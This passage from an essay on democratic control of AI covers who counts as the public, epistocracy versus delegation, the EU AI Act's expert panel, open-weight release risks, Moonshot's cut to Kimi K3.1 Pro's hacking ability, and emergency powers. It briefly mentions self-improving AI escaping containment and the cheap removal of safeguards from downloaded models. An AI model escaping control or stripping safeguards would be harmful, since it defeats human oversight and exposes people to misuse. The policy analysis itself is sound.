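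Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process that represents oppressed groups and gives their views real weight is likely to help prevent such injustices. They grant that other methods may work better, but their main case for inclusion doesn't rest on results. *Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) is more hopeful about results, and recommends "maximum feasible participation" to make public-sector AI fairer to vulnerable groups, who have suffered from deepening inequality as governments adopted AI.

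Whether participation is the right remedy depends on the injustice. If a system wrongly rejects applicants, the urgent task is to correct it and compensate them, and it matters less who does so. But if officials designed a welfare system without asking any claimants what they needed, that exclusion was part of the injustice, so the remedy includes asking them.

But including people in a discussion may not be enough. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a case in which people of colour were asked to speak about microaggressions (small everyday slights) and then had to justify that each one was not a misunderstanding. They could hardly ever prove this, so there was little point in testifying. Wielinga and Buijsman think the listeners could learn more about the subject and stop demanding unrealistic evidence. That requires changing the institution, which is the kind of reform Himmelreich prefers.

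### Who counts as the public

Anyone who wants the public to take part in decisions about AI must say who belongs to the public. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. It usually concerns states, which must decide who shares equal rights and responsibilities as a citizen. AI makes the problem harder because companies can sell software and data almost anywhere, so "the society that lives under AI is the global society", as Himmelreich puts it.

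The all-affected interests principle gives an equal say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It explains why it seems unfair for a few executives in one country to shape what people learn, buy and believe in another. But it would require a company that releases a popular chatbot to include much of the world in its decisions, which is impossible in practice. The principle may also be circular, because who is affected depends on what the decision is, which depends on who takes part in it.

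The all-subjected principle is narrower because it gives a say only to people whom a body coerces into following its decisions. Suppose a government makes its citizens record their health in an AI app every week during a pandemic and prosecutes those who refuse. Both principles would give these citizens a say over the app. If a Brazilian teenager chooses to use an American company's chatbot, only the all-affected principle would give her a say in how the company designs it.

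How much the all-affected and all-subjected principles differ depends on what counts as coercion. Maas and Moreno Inglés believe people are coerced whenever they cannot opt out of a technology. On that view, the all-subjected principle covers almost as many people as the all-affected principle, so their argument for participation makes the boundary problem worse. They avoid the most demanding version by asking for representatives and by letting the relevant public vary with the system, so that a hospital's diagnostic tool involves far fewer people than ChatGPT.

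Another way to narrow down which members of the public to consult is to start with the task the AI performs. If a warehouse uses AI to set the pace of work, the workers who have to keep up are the obvious people to consult about the algorithm. This approach doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because it has no single task and its developer cannot know everyone it will affect.

### Outsiders, employees and the state

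The boundary problem is less serious if outsiders only contribute their views. Companies already invite customers to test products before release without treating them as the engineers' equals. It is harder to decide whether outsiders should have the same authority as employees in a company's research or on its internal oversight bodies.

There is a case against giving outsiders an equal vote on a company's AI. Employees share a workplace and, to some extent, a culture, which may help them deliberate together. They must also follow their managers' orders or risk losing their jobs. Outsiders may be affected by the company's AI, but they usually lack these ties. They can contribute knowledge that improves a product without having an equal vote on it. The educational value of taking part doesn't require an equal vote either, because outsiders can learn about AI in other ways.

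This argument is convincing for an ordinary software company but less so for a dominant platform that can end a small trader's business by suspending her account, since she is subject to its rules much as its employees are. Members of an oversight body who share a culture may also overlook the same harms because they think alike.

Including outsiders may also do little to change what a company does. Managers often know what their ethics staff would advise but care more about profit, and a company that ignores its own experts is unlikely to defer to outsiders. By 2023, several of the largest technology companies were calling for AI to be democratised while laying off many of their own responsible-AI staff.

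Workplace democracy addresses this imbalance by giving workers power over how their company is run. Workers may elect a works council or, as in Germany's system of codetermination, some members of the company's supervisory board. They may also own the company. More than 4,000 Google employees once signed a letter asking the company to end a partnership with the US military. Managers can ignore a letter, but employees with enough board seats could block such a partnership.

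Critics usually object that workplace democracy makes companies less efficient and restricts owners who want to organise a business according to their own values. These are real drawbacks, though employees also have an interest in controlling the place where they spend their working lives. A more serious problem is that employees may favour decisions that harm the public. Employees who share in the profits have more reason to release a lucrative but harmful product, and a unanimous staff vote would make the release look more legitimate.

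State control is therefore still necessary. Elected legislatures can require companies to share power with their workers, and can forbid products that the workers would happily sell. It doesn't require a new answer to the boundary problem, because it relies on the citizens who already elect the legislature. But it leaves out people abroad. Companies outside the EU sometimes adopt its rules everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), so European voters may shape a product for the Brazilian teenager, who has no vote in Europe. Her own parliament can regulate the product in Brazil, but it may have much less influence over the company.

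Even so, the public can have more control over AI while participating less. It has more control over an AI company that consults nobody but needs a licence from a regulator answerable to parliament than over one that consults 10,000 users every year and is free to ignore them. This depends on real supervision, which Dutch councils lack when their civil servants introduce systems without asking them. Himmelreich favours better administrative decision-making, which could improve supervision, for instance by requiring civil servants to explain each system to the council. A citizens' assembly would then be useful mainly when both officials and councillors had failed to hear someone.

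## The case for leaving some decisions to experts

A regulator that licenses AI models needs staff who can test them, and few legislators could do that work. People cite this in support of both epistocracy and delegation, but defenders of epistocracy have much more to prove.

### Whether the competent should rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a moderate epistocracy in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), starting from criminal trials. He argues that if a jury convicts a defendant while ignoring the evidence, or because the defendant is a Muslim, the state should not enforce the verdict, even if the defendant is guilty. From this he infers a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if those who decide are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or make the decision in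 an incompetent or morally unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury's good verdicts in other cases do not justify enforcing a bad one.

Government decisions resemble verdicts because the stakes are high and people cannot opt out of them. Voters choose who governs, so Brennan holds them to the same principle. He thinks a vote is a share of power over other people, which nobody has a basic right to. He would keep elections but limit the vote to citizens who can demonstrate competence, much as democracies already exclude children. He claims only that this would be less unjust than letting every adult vote, not that it would be fully just.

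The competence principle is plausible, but it requires only that decision-makers be competent, not that they be the most competent people available. When a court discovers that a jury was careless, it can order a new trial before other ordinary people, but it does not hand the case to law professors. Careless experts also violate the principle. An official who buys a fraud detector without checking its error rate has decided incompetently, however qualified they are. The principle is therefore a better argument for demanding care from whoever decides than for ranking citizens by what they know.

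David Estlund, another philosopher, denies that knowledge alone entitles anyone to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he rejects: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, those who know them should rule, and so the elite should rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones are better. But he thinks that nothing follows from this about who should have authority, and he calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An accountant may know better than her neighbour how he should spend his money, but she may not take over his bank account.

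An epistocrat could try to show why expertise should confer authority. Estlund's test for any such argument is whether all reasonable citizens could accept it. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), he considered the idea of giving economists or college graduates more power. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups should be trusted with it, and Estlund thinks that possibility is enough to defeat the proposal, even if the doubt is mistaken. Citizens could easily have similar doubts about AI experts, since many of the people who know most about large models work for the companies that sell them.

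Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses*, and added that his question, "What makes you boss?", can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. The engineers at a safety regulator have one, because parliament gave them the job.

Brennan replies, in a passage Caplan quotes with approval in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that he claims only that incompetence removes the right to rule, not that knowledge confers it. This avoids the fallacy as Estlund states it, but citizens who kept the vote would still rule over those who lost it, who could still ask what made the others boss. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects instead to Estlund's test, which he thinks would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. A democrat can answer that equal votes require no ranking of citizens, and so give reasonable people less to object to. That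 seems right, but it shows only that democracy is the least objectionable arrangement, not that everybody must accept it.

Robert Dahl doubted that experts have the knowledge that ruling requires. He called rule by experts "guardianship", after Plato's guardians, and in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he examined it where it looks most attractive. Nuclear strategy is technical, and a mistake could do enormous harm. But Dahl argued that good decisions about it also need moral judgement, to which specialists have no special claim. Suppose one strategy makes a small war more likely and an all-out war less likely. Physicists and strategists may be able to estimate both probabilities, but their training does not teach them which danger a country ought to accept.

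The same is true of AI. An evaluator might estimate a 1% chance that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon within a year. Knowing how to test models does not settle whether the medicines it could help to discover are worth that risk. Dahl's argument means that evaluators cannot claim better judgement than voters on this part of the decision, which may be the most important part, though it does not show that voters have better moral judgement.

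### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

If experts are better at only part of a decision, a democracy could give them that part. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed such a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose the aims of their society, including how to trade them off against each other, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. On this account, citizens who know little economics can still govern, as long as the others pursue the aims citizens chose. In later work, Christiano relied partly on people who understand some of the experts' work, such as politicians' advisers, to connect the two groups.

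The division is harder to maintain when a choice of means also settles a question of value. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* describes how a decision threshold, which looks like a technical setting, turns an algorithm's prediction into a yes or a no. The city's fraud detector raised this problem when it made false accusations. A health service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease faces the same problem, because a lower threshold finds more cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist.

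A statistician can work out the best threshold once somebody has said how bad each mistake is. If a missed case does harm *m* and a needless appointment does harm *c*, the service should refer every patient whose probability of disease is above *c*/(*c* + *m*). The cutoff is one in five if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless appointment, and one in 20 if it is 19 times as bad. Experts can supply the formula, but the ratio between the harms is what Christiano would call an aim.

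So Christiano's division can pass this test if somebody makes the ratio explicit and a public body chooses it. Legislators rarely choose one explicitly. For example, a minister who tells a health service to "find as much disease as is practical" leaves the ratio to whoever configures the software.

The aims that nearly everyone shares are too general to instruct an expert, and disputes arise when someone has to apply them. John Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90% supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. But Nelson observes that people who all favour fairness disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. He thinks experts cannot work out citizens' goals in advance, because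 people form them through politics, by trial and error. If so, experts should report the trade-offs they discover to the public's representatives, who can then give more precise instructions.

### Clinical referrals

The philosopher Sune Holm defends a larger role for accuracy in one medical setting. His example is IDx-DR, the first medical AI device that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved for marketing. A family doctor uploads photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas, and within minutes the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another screening in 12 months. Holm argues that when a referral decision simply follows this recommendation, its legitimacy, and so whether patients should accept it, depends wholly on how accurate the procedure is and how fairly it distributes its mistakes.

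On this view, nobody has to be able to explain the software's result. The software may also apply different thresholds to different groups if this spreads the mistakes more fairly without losing too much accuracy. Holm justifies this by arguing that referrals ration specialists' scarce time across a whole population. If a patient complained that someone with the same score saw a specialist, he would reply that "the decision is not really about you". He does not extend this view to treatment choices, which should reflect the individual patient's needs and values.

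Fairness is the difficult part. Suppose the software makes five mistakes among 80 patients from a majority group and five among 20 from a minority. The number of mistakes is the same, but the error rate is 25% for minority patients and about 6% for majority patients. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a case in which even theories of justice conflict. Trained staff detect 90% of the patients who need a specialist. An algorithm would detect 97% of those in one ethnic group and 100% of everyone else. Both groups would gain, but a gap would open between them. A strong egalitarian would forbid the algorithm, whereas a prioritarian, who cares most about improving the position of the worst-off, could allow it.

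More accuracy will not settle that disagreement. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* found that the public is also divided over whether algorithms should maximise accuracy or equalise their impact across groups. Somebody therefore needs the authority to choose a standard of fairness, and that authority cannot come from accuracy or fairness.

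Holm's argument also assumes that people already accept a health system in which doctors control access to specialists, so it is narrower than it first appears. Accuracy and fairness may be all that a patient can demand of a single referral, but the referral system and its standard of fairness get their authority from a democratic decision. Holm's view then describes how to judge a delegated task once a public body has defined it.

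### What a parliament can safely delegate

Central banks are the best-known example of delegation to experts. In Britain the government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that expertise alone cannot justify this independence, because ministers could hire economists to advise them. The better reason is that ministers cannot credibly commit to low inflation. A minister facing an election is tempted to cut rates, and businesses that expect this will raise their prices in advance.

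Tucker would let a legislature insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only under demanding conditions, of which these matter most for AI:

- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor the agency's progress.
- Society's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
- Elected politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work.
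- The agency will not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

The last condition cannot rule out every effect on who gains and who loses. A rise in interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers, and central banks could not do their job if such effects were forbidden. Tucker argues that elected politicians should make the big choices about who gains and who loses, even if the agency's decisions have side effects.

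Drug regulators exercise more judgement. Nelson traces agencies such as the FDA to widely shared public values, including dismay at the harm done by snake-oil medicines, so few people dispute their general purpose. But suppose a drug for a fatal disease gives 200 of every 1,000 patients an extra year of life and kills five early. Pharmacologists can establish those numbers, but patients may be better judges of whether the risk is worth taking. Delegation still works fairly well here because the regulator examines one product at a time and can ask patients what risks they would accept, and the legislature can change the approval standard if it dislikes the results.

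A regulator with a general duty to "make AI safe" would fall well short of Tucker's conditions. Safety has no agreed measure comparable to the rate of inflation, people disagree about how much usefulness to give up for it, and nobody knows how well many of the available tests work. Parliament could come much closer to meeting the conditions by giving an agency a narrower task, such as testing whether models give effective help with making nerve agents and blocking the release of those that do. Someone who fears an imminent disaster may reply that there is no time to wait until the conditions are met. That is a reason to give an agency broad powers that lapse after, say, two years unless parliament renews them.

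### Europe's scientific panel and the standards bodies

The European Union's AI Act gives experts a smaller role than central bankers have. It provides for a scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission chooses the members for their scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. They advise on how to test models and on which models pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

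The panel's most important power is to send a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work. The panel cannot fine a company, ban a model or force the Commission to act on an alert.

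This arrangement largely answers Estlund's objection, because the experts advise and a body with legal authority decides. But European voters influence the Commission only indirectly, and the advice is not purely technical. Experts have to decide which harms count and how much they matter when they judge whether a danger is large enough for an alert.

Standards bodies have a less visible but possibly more powerful role. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" and its accuracy "appropriate". European standards organisations are supposed to turn such requirements into detailed technical standards, and the law presumes that a company following the official standards complies with the requirements they cover. A committee of specialists writing a risk management standard may therefore decide how much risk is acceptable.

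Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects to this using the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics", which means politics within a specialised part of society. Standards committees and professional communities of data scientists settle disputes by their own methods and rules of evidence, and exclude people without the right qualifications. They can specify how reliable a child-protection system must be, but they do not ask whether AI should have any role in child protection. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also describes a "new technocracy", in which experts claim only to serve an elected government's purposes while their statistical models classify some kinds of family as inherently risky.

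The objection is compatible with leaving some technical choices to experts, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons denies that the public should supervise all of them. Committees could write standards for measuring false alarms and let legislators set the maximum rate. Legislators or a citizens' assembly would need expert advice to choose that rate. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that the experts should compete, since a single group of advisers can capture the people it advises.

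### Whether there are experts in values

All of this assumes that experts know about facts and the public decides about values. Erich Riesen and Boespflug reject that assumption in *Aligning with ideal values* (2025), where they propose to anchor AI in moral expertise. The programme of Texas A&M University's *Bovay Engineering and Applied Ethics Workshop* describes a talk by Riesen on how this might work. Developers would treat the choice of a model's values as a vote that combines the preferences of experts rather than those of the public. On this view, it is a mistake to infer what a model ought to do from a compromise among the public, which reveals only what people happen to want.

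The objection that a vote shows only what people prefer has some force, since majorities have approved of terrible things. But it also applies to a vote among experts, unless they are more likely to be right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel asks who the moral expert is and what criteria could identify the "most moral" agent. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 of them in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training contributes to it. They disagreed about what it consists of, so whoever chose the experts would have to take a side.

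People can believe in moral expertise without believing that experts should rule. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023), in *Liberal-Democratic Values and Philosophers' Beliefs about Moral Expertise*, discuss William R. Smith's suggestion that philosophers doubt such expertise because they mistakenly think it conflicts with liberal democracy. The two are compatible if experts advise rather than decide. Hospital ethicists, for example, can point out a consideration that a family has missed and still leave the decision to the family.

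Experts and the public could also share the work of choosing a model's values. Steingrüber and Baum break the task into identifying the reasons that bear on a situation, judging how strong they are, and combining them into a verdict. The public might list the reasons, for example, and experts might add missing ones or veto some of those listed. Vetoing a reason, unlike adding one, goes beyond advice and exercises authority, so it needs the kind of justification that Estlund asks for.

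The usual methods of training AI models do not settle who should choose the models' values. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three methods: collecting moral judgements from crowds, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and training them on a written list of principles. They concluded that none can justify a model's answers to moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a model, whether the values come from experts or the public.

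### When the best expert is an AI

The hardest case for defenders of democracy is an AI that makes better decisions than any person or group. Donahue calls rule by such a system "AI epistocracy" and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. Dahl's objection, for example, would fail if the AI were better than people at both estimating and judging moral risks. People would also have less reason to suspect an expert class of looking after itself, though they could still suspect the company that built the AI.

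Donahue instead offers the objection from collective moral achievement, illustrated earlier by the example of the cruel punishment. If an AI rules, the punishment may end sooner, but the people will get no credit for ending it. Donahue thinks that every form of epistocracy denies peoples an adequate opportunity for such achievements, so the objection applies to rule by human experts as well as by AI, even if the rulers always decide correctly.

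But the people harmed by a slow decision are often not the ones who achieve something by making it. If the citizens take 40 years to abolish the punishment, the prisoners who suffer it in the meantime might reasonably have preferred to let the AI decide. The objection is also weak when applied to an AI that only runs the power grid or approves medicines, and much stronger when applied to one that writes the criminal law.

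In this case, legal safeguards may be weaker than they look. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) holds that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals, and questions whether anyone would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considers superintelligent. Deference to the AI would then be blind. Parliament might keep the legal power to dismiss the AI but never feel able to use it.

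This threatens delegation as well as epistocracy. A parliament that doubts its central bank can consult other economists, but if an AI is better than every human expert, no human adviser can check its reasoning in the same way. Parliament could still judge the AI by its results or compare it with rival systems. Results would work well enough for tasks where success can be measured clearly and early, such as preventing power cuts. But people would need to settle what the right balance between liberty and security was before they could judge from results whether the AI had struck it.

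## The case for restricting public control on grounds of safety and security

Even if the public judged as well as any expert, it could make a mistake it could not undo, reach the right decision too late, or vote to give everyone a tool that a few people would use to kill. People who want to limit public control over AI for safety reasons cite all three dangers, but each supports a different conclusion.

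### Mistakes the next election cannot correct

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* (1835) that the great privilege of the Americans was being able to repair their mistakes. Voters who choose a bad tax policy can reverse it after the next election. They don't need to be wise for this to work, as long as they notice that something has gone wrong. If a mistake can't be repaired, democracy loses this advantage over other ways of deciding.

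Open weights are the clearest example in AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and close accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic does both, and that neither is possible with a model people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, adds that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. It would therefore be hard even to find all the copies.

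An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw a model matters. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. It would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe and do net harm of 30 a year if it is dangerous, and one year of either testing or use would reveal which it is. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw a dangerous model after a year, so immediate release has an expected value of 74, slightly more than the 72 from testing for a year first. If the developer publishes the weights, waiting is still worth 72, but immediate release is worth only 20, because a dangerous model would go on doing harm for all ten years.

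This calculation gives a parliament, a regulator or a company the same reason to wait until it knows more. It supports reducing public control only if the public is more likely to rush than whoever would decide instead. The best-known releases don't suggest that, since companies chose to publish the weights of the leading open models without a public vote. Closed models can cause irreversible harm too. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the most urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside the leading laboratories until nobody can contain it, and that stopping this does not require a ban on open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in defending them, but private decisions can still be irreversible.

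Supporters of democracy also have reasons to be careful with irreversible decisions, which take choices away from later voters. Some constitutions already slow such decisions down. Sweden amends its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. A parliament could require two votes, six months apart, before anyone publishes the weights of a model above some level of danger. This would prevent today's majority from acting immediately, but elected representatives would still make the decision.

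Some irreversible releases do no lasting harm. Copies of the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023 still circulate, but few people worry about them now because better models have since come out. A model that finds software flaws may become less dangerous as programmers fix those flaws. Instructions for making a pathogen do not go out of date in the same way. The argument from irreversibility is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking.

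Keeping models closed can also do damage that is hard to repair. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who needs an AI model to plan a protest. Her government may obtain questions she sends to a company's servers, whereas a model on her own laptop keeps them private. If those questions lead to her arrest, she cannot undo it by voting. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to power the assistants activists need. Whole countries may also be at risk. In TIME in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who runs a research centre on AI risks, argued that leaving very capable AI to a few profit-driven companies could endanger "democratic sovereignty". A legislature can lift a ban on open weights more easily than it can recall weights already released, but by the time it lifts the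 ban, the companies may be harder to regulate.

### Limiting access without limiting the public's control

The argument from misuse is that the risk grows with the number of people who can use a model. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to attempt mass murder. If a government licenses 1,000 researchers to use it, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would do so, even without vetting. If 10 million people download it, about ten of them would. It does not help much that most users mean well if a single successful attempt would be catastrophic.

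Acosta-Navas and colleagues illustrate this danger with the uranium in a children's science kit. The rules that now keep uranium out of toys limited who could handle it but left elected governments in charge of uranium policy. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress made fissile material government property and gave control of it to a civilian commission. Bengio and Privitera likewise propose restricting access to potentially destructive AI systems while keeping them under democratic oversight.

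Access to AI and democratic control over it can vary independently. In October 2026 China's government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, which would narrow access without giving any electorate more control, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In September 2026 the US Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. In that case, an elected legislature would be widening access to some models.

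The same distinction helps to interpret a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and "people having the agency". According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman would not give up the benefits in return for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, from the harms he would accept. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains.

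Countries make a similar value judgement when they allow cars, accepting that some people will die on the roads. But legislatures set the speed limits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice", and cites polls that suggest most Americans would choose more caution. The objection is strongest for victims of scams and hacks, who may never have used ChatGPT and so gained no agency from it. Because Amodei is also unelected, the objection applies equally to a company that chooses caution.

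Altman seems to use "agency" to mean what each person can do with AI. Democratic control is a power that people exercise together, and they could use it to accept or refuse the trade he recommends. If a parliament decided, after debate, that wide access to a chatbot was worth a certain amount of fraud, the policy might be the same as OpenAI's, but Austin's objection would no longer apply.

Restricting access to AI to prevent misuse weakens public control when it gives too much power to those who keep access. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons let a president kill millions of people without the vote in Congress that the US constitution requires for war. Citizens had no access to the weapons and also lost much of their control over them. A law that confined the strongest models to three companies and the army could have a similar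 effect unless it also gave legislators and courts the means to supervise them.

The other is when one country's voters accept a risk that falls on people elsewhere. In September and October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Korean depositors had no say in the model's release, and a vote in another country would not have given them one. An international agreement could limit what each electorate may permit, and could still be democratic if elected governments negotiated it and were free to leave it.

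### Open weights in late 2026

By late 2026, companies were publicly fighting over open weights. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted the United States to build more open models, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favoured more caution. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These commercial interests are a reason to want somebody else to decide, though they don't make either man wrong.

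Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered a compromise in October 2026 with its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and trained the version whose weights it would publish.

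The company then tested how much hacking ability the model had lost. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. So the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They seem to have done little harm to ordinary programming. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

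A model that solves four in five such tasks is still a powerful hacking tool. In its defence, Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. According to AsiaOne, the company did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting small organisations check old software that nobody else reviews. This defensive use is a real difference from uranium, which offers little protection against others who have it.

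But a limit defined relative to the frontier rises as the frontier advances. If closed models become twice as dangerous next year, Moonshot's principle would allow open models to become almost twice as dangerous too, even though companies can monitor the closed ones and nobody can monitor the open ones. A legislature might prefer a fixed limit, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that can break into a hospital's network unaided. The legislature would need its own testers, because Moonshot measured its model on an internal test that outsiders cannot check. The limit would also have to apply to Moonshot's rivals. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so anyone who wanted a better hacking tool could download that model instead.

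The chairs of the two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs concluded that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They also warned that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

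The chairs' main comparison was with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, since an inspector can find a radio on a mast more easily than a renamed model inside an app.

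Much of the report concerns dependence on China, which is a separate problem from misuse by criminals. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative", and it finds that the United States lacks a competitive open model at the price the market demands. These legislators want companies to have a safer supplier, which need not mean less access to open weights. An American open model with the same hacking ability would ease their concern about China but would be just as useful to criminals.

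A legislature that wanted to restrict open weights would have to act before they were published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of the weights once they are released. An elected government may have the right to restrict a model but be unable to do so if a company in another country has already published it.

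### When a legislature is too slow

The House investigation supports the argument from speed. In September 2026, an American developer found that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, people had considered Mythos Preview, an American model, too dangerous for general release. A dangerous ability went from restricted to freely available in less time than two committees needed to write a report, which is only the first step in making a law.

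Some of this slowness comes from a choice to spend little on oversight. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) points out that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, whereas the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. We can't judge how fast a well-funded regulator would be by looking at one with less than a two-hundredth of that amount.

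If ordinary procedures are too slow even with enough money, a government might claim emergency powers. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter gave the classic defence of them in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He argued that the procedures of a free government suit peaceful times, and that in a crisis it may have to concentrate power to survive. His model was the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a danger, normally for no more than six months. Rossiter required that someone other than the person who will hold the power declare the emergency, that the law provide for the emergency's end, that the measures not outlast the crisis, and that whoever used the power answer for it afterwards.

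These conditions fit some AI incidents well. Suppose a hosted model starts helping people break into hospital networks. Parliament would give up very little control if it had already authorised a regulator to suspend any such model for 30 days, provided that a court confirmed the danger within three days and legislators reviewed the order when it ended.

Rossiter's assumption that a crisis ends and normal government resumes fits rapid progress in AI badly. If new models keep appearing every few months for ten years, a government that treats each one as an emergency will hold emergency powers for ten years. Temporary measures can last a long time even without such a reason. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

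An executive that can act quickly may not act cautiously. Austin recounts that in September 2026, President Trump threatened AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow down development. Later that month, the companies' leaders went to the White House and signed a voluntary safety accord whose text describes it as "morally binding". Both happened much faster than legislation could have, without a vote by the public or Congress. Emergency powers granted for the sake of safety could go to someone who wants to speed up development.

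Scarry goes further in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), rejecting the assumption that people in danger must choose between thinking and acting. She argues that governments use claims of emergency to persuade citizens to stop deliberating, but that the best emergency responses result from earlier deliberation. A bystander can give a stranger CPR within seconds because doctors have already worked out the procedure and taught it to the public. Switzerland built fallout shelters for its population in peacetime so that nobody would have to debate who deserved a place during an attack.

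Much of AI policy could work like this. A parliament can decide this year what must happen if a test shows that a model can design a nerve agent, including who orders the halt, who checks the test and how the developer can appeal. Officials would then have to carry out that decision when the test result arrives. Ovadya and colleagues' level 4, at which a planned release automatically starts a binding process, works the same way.

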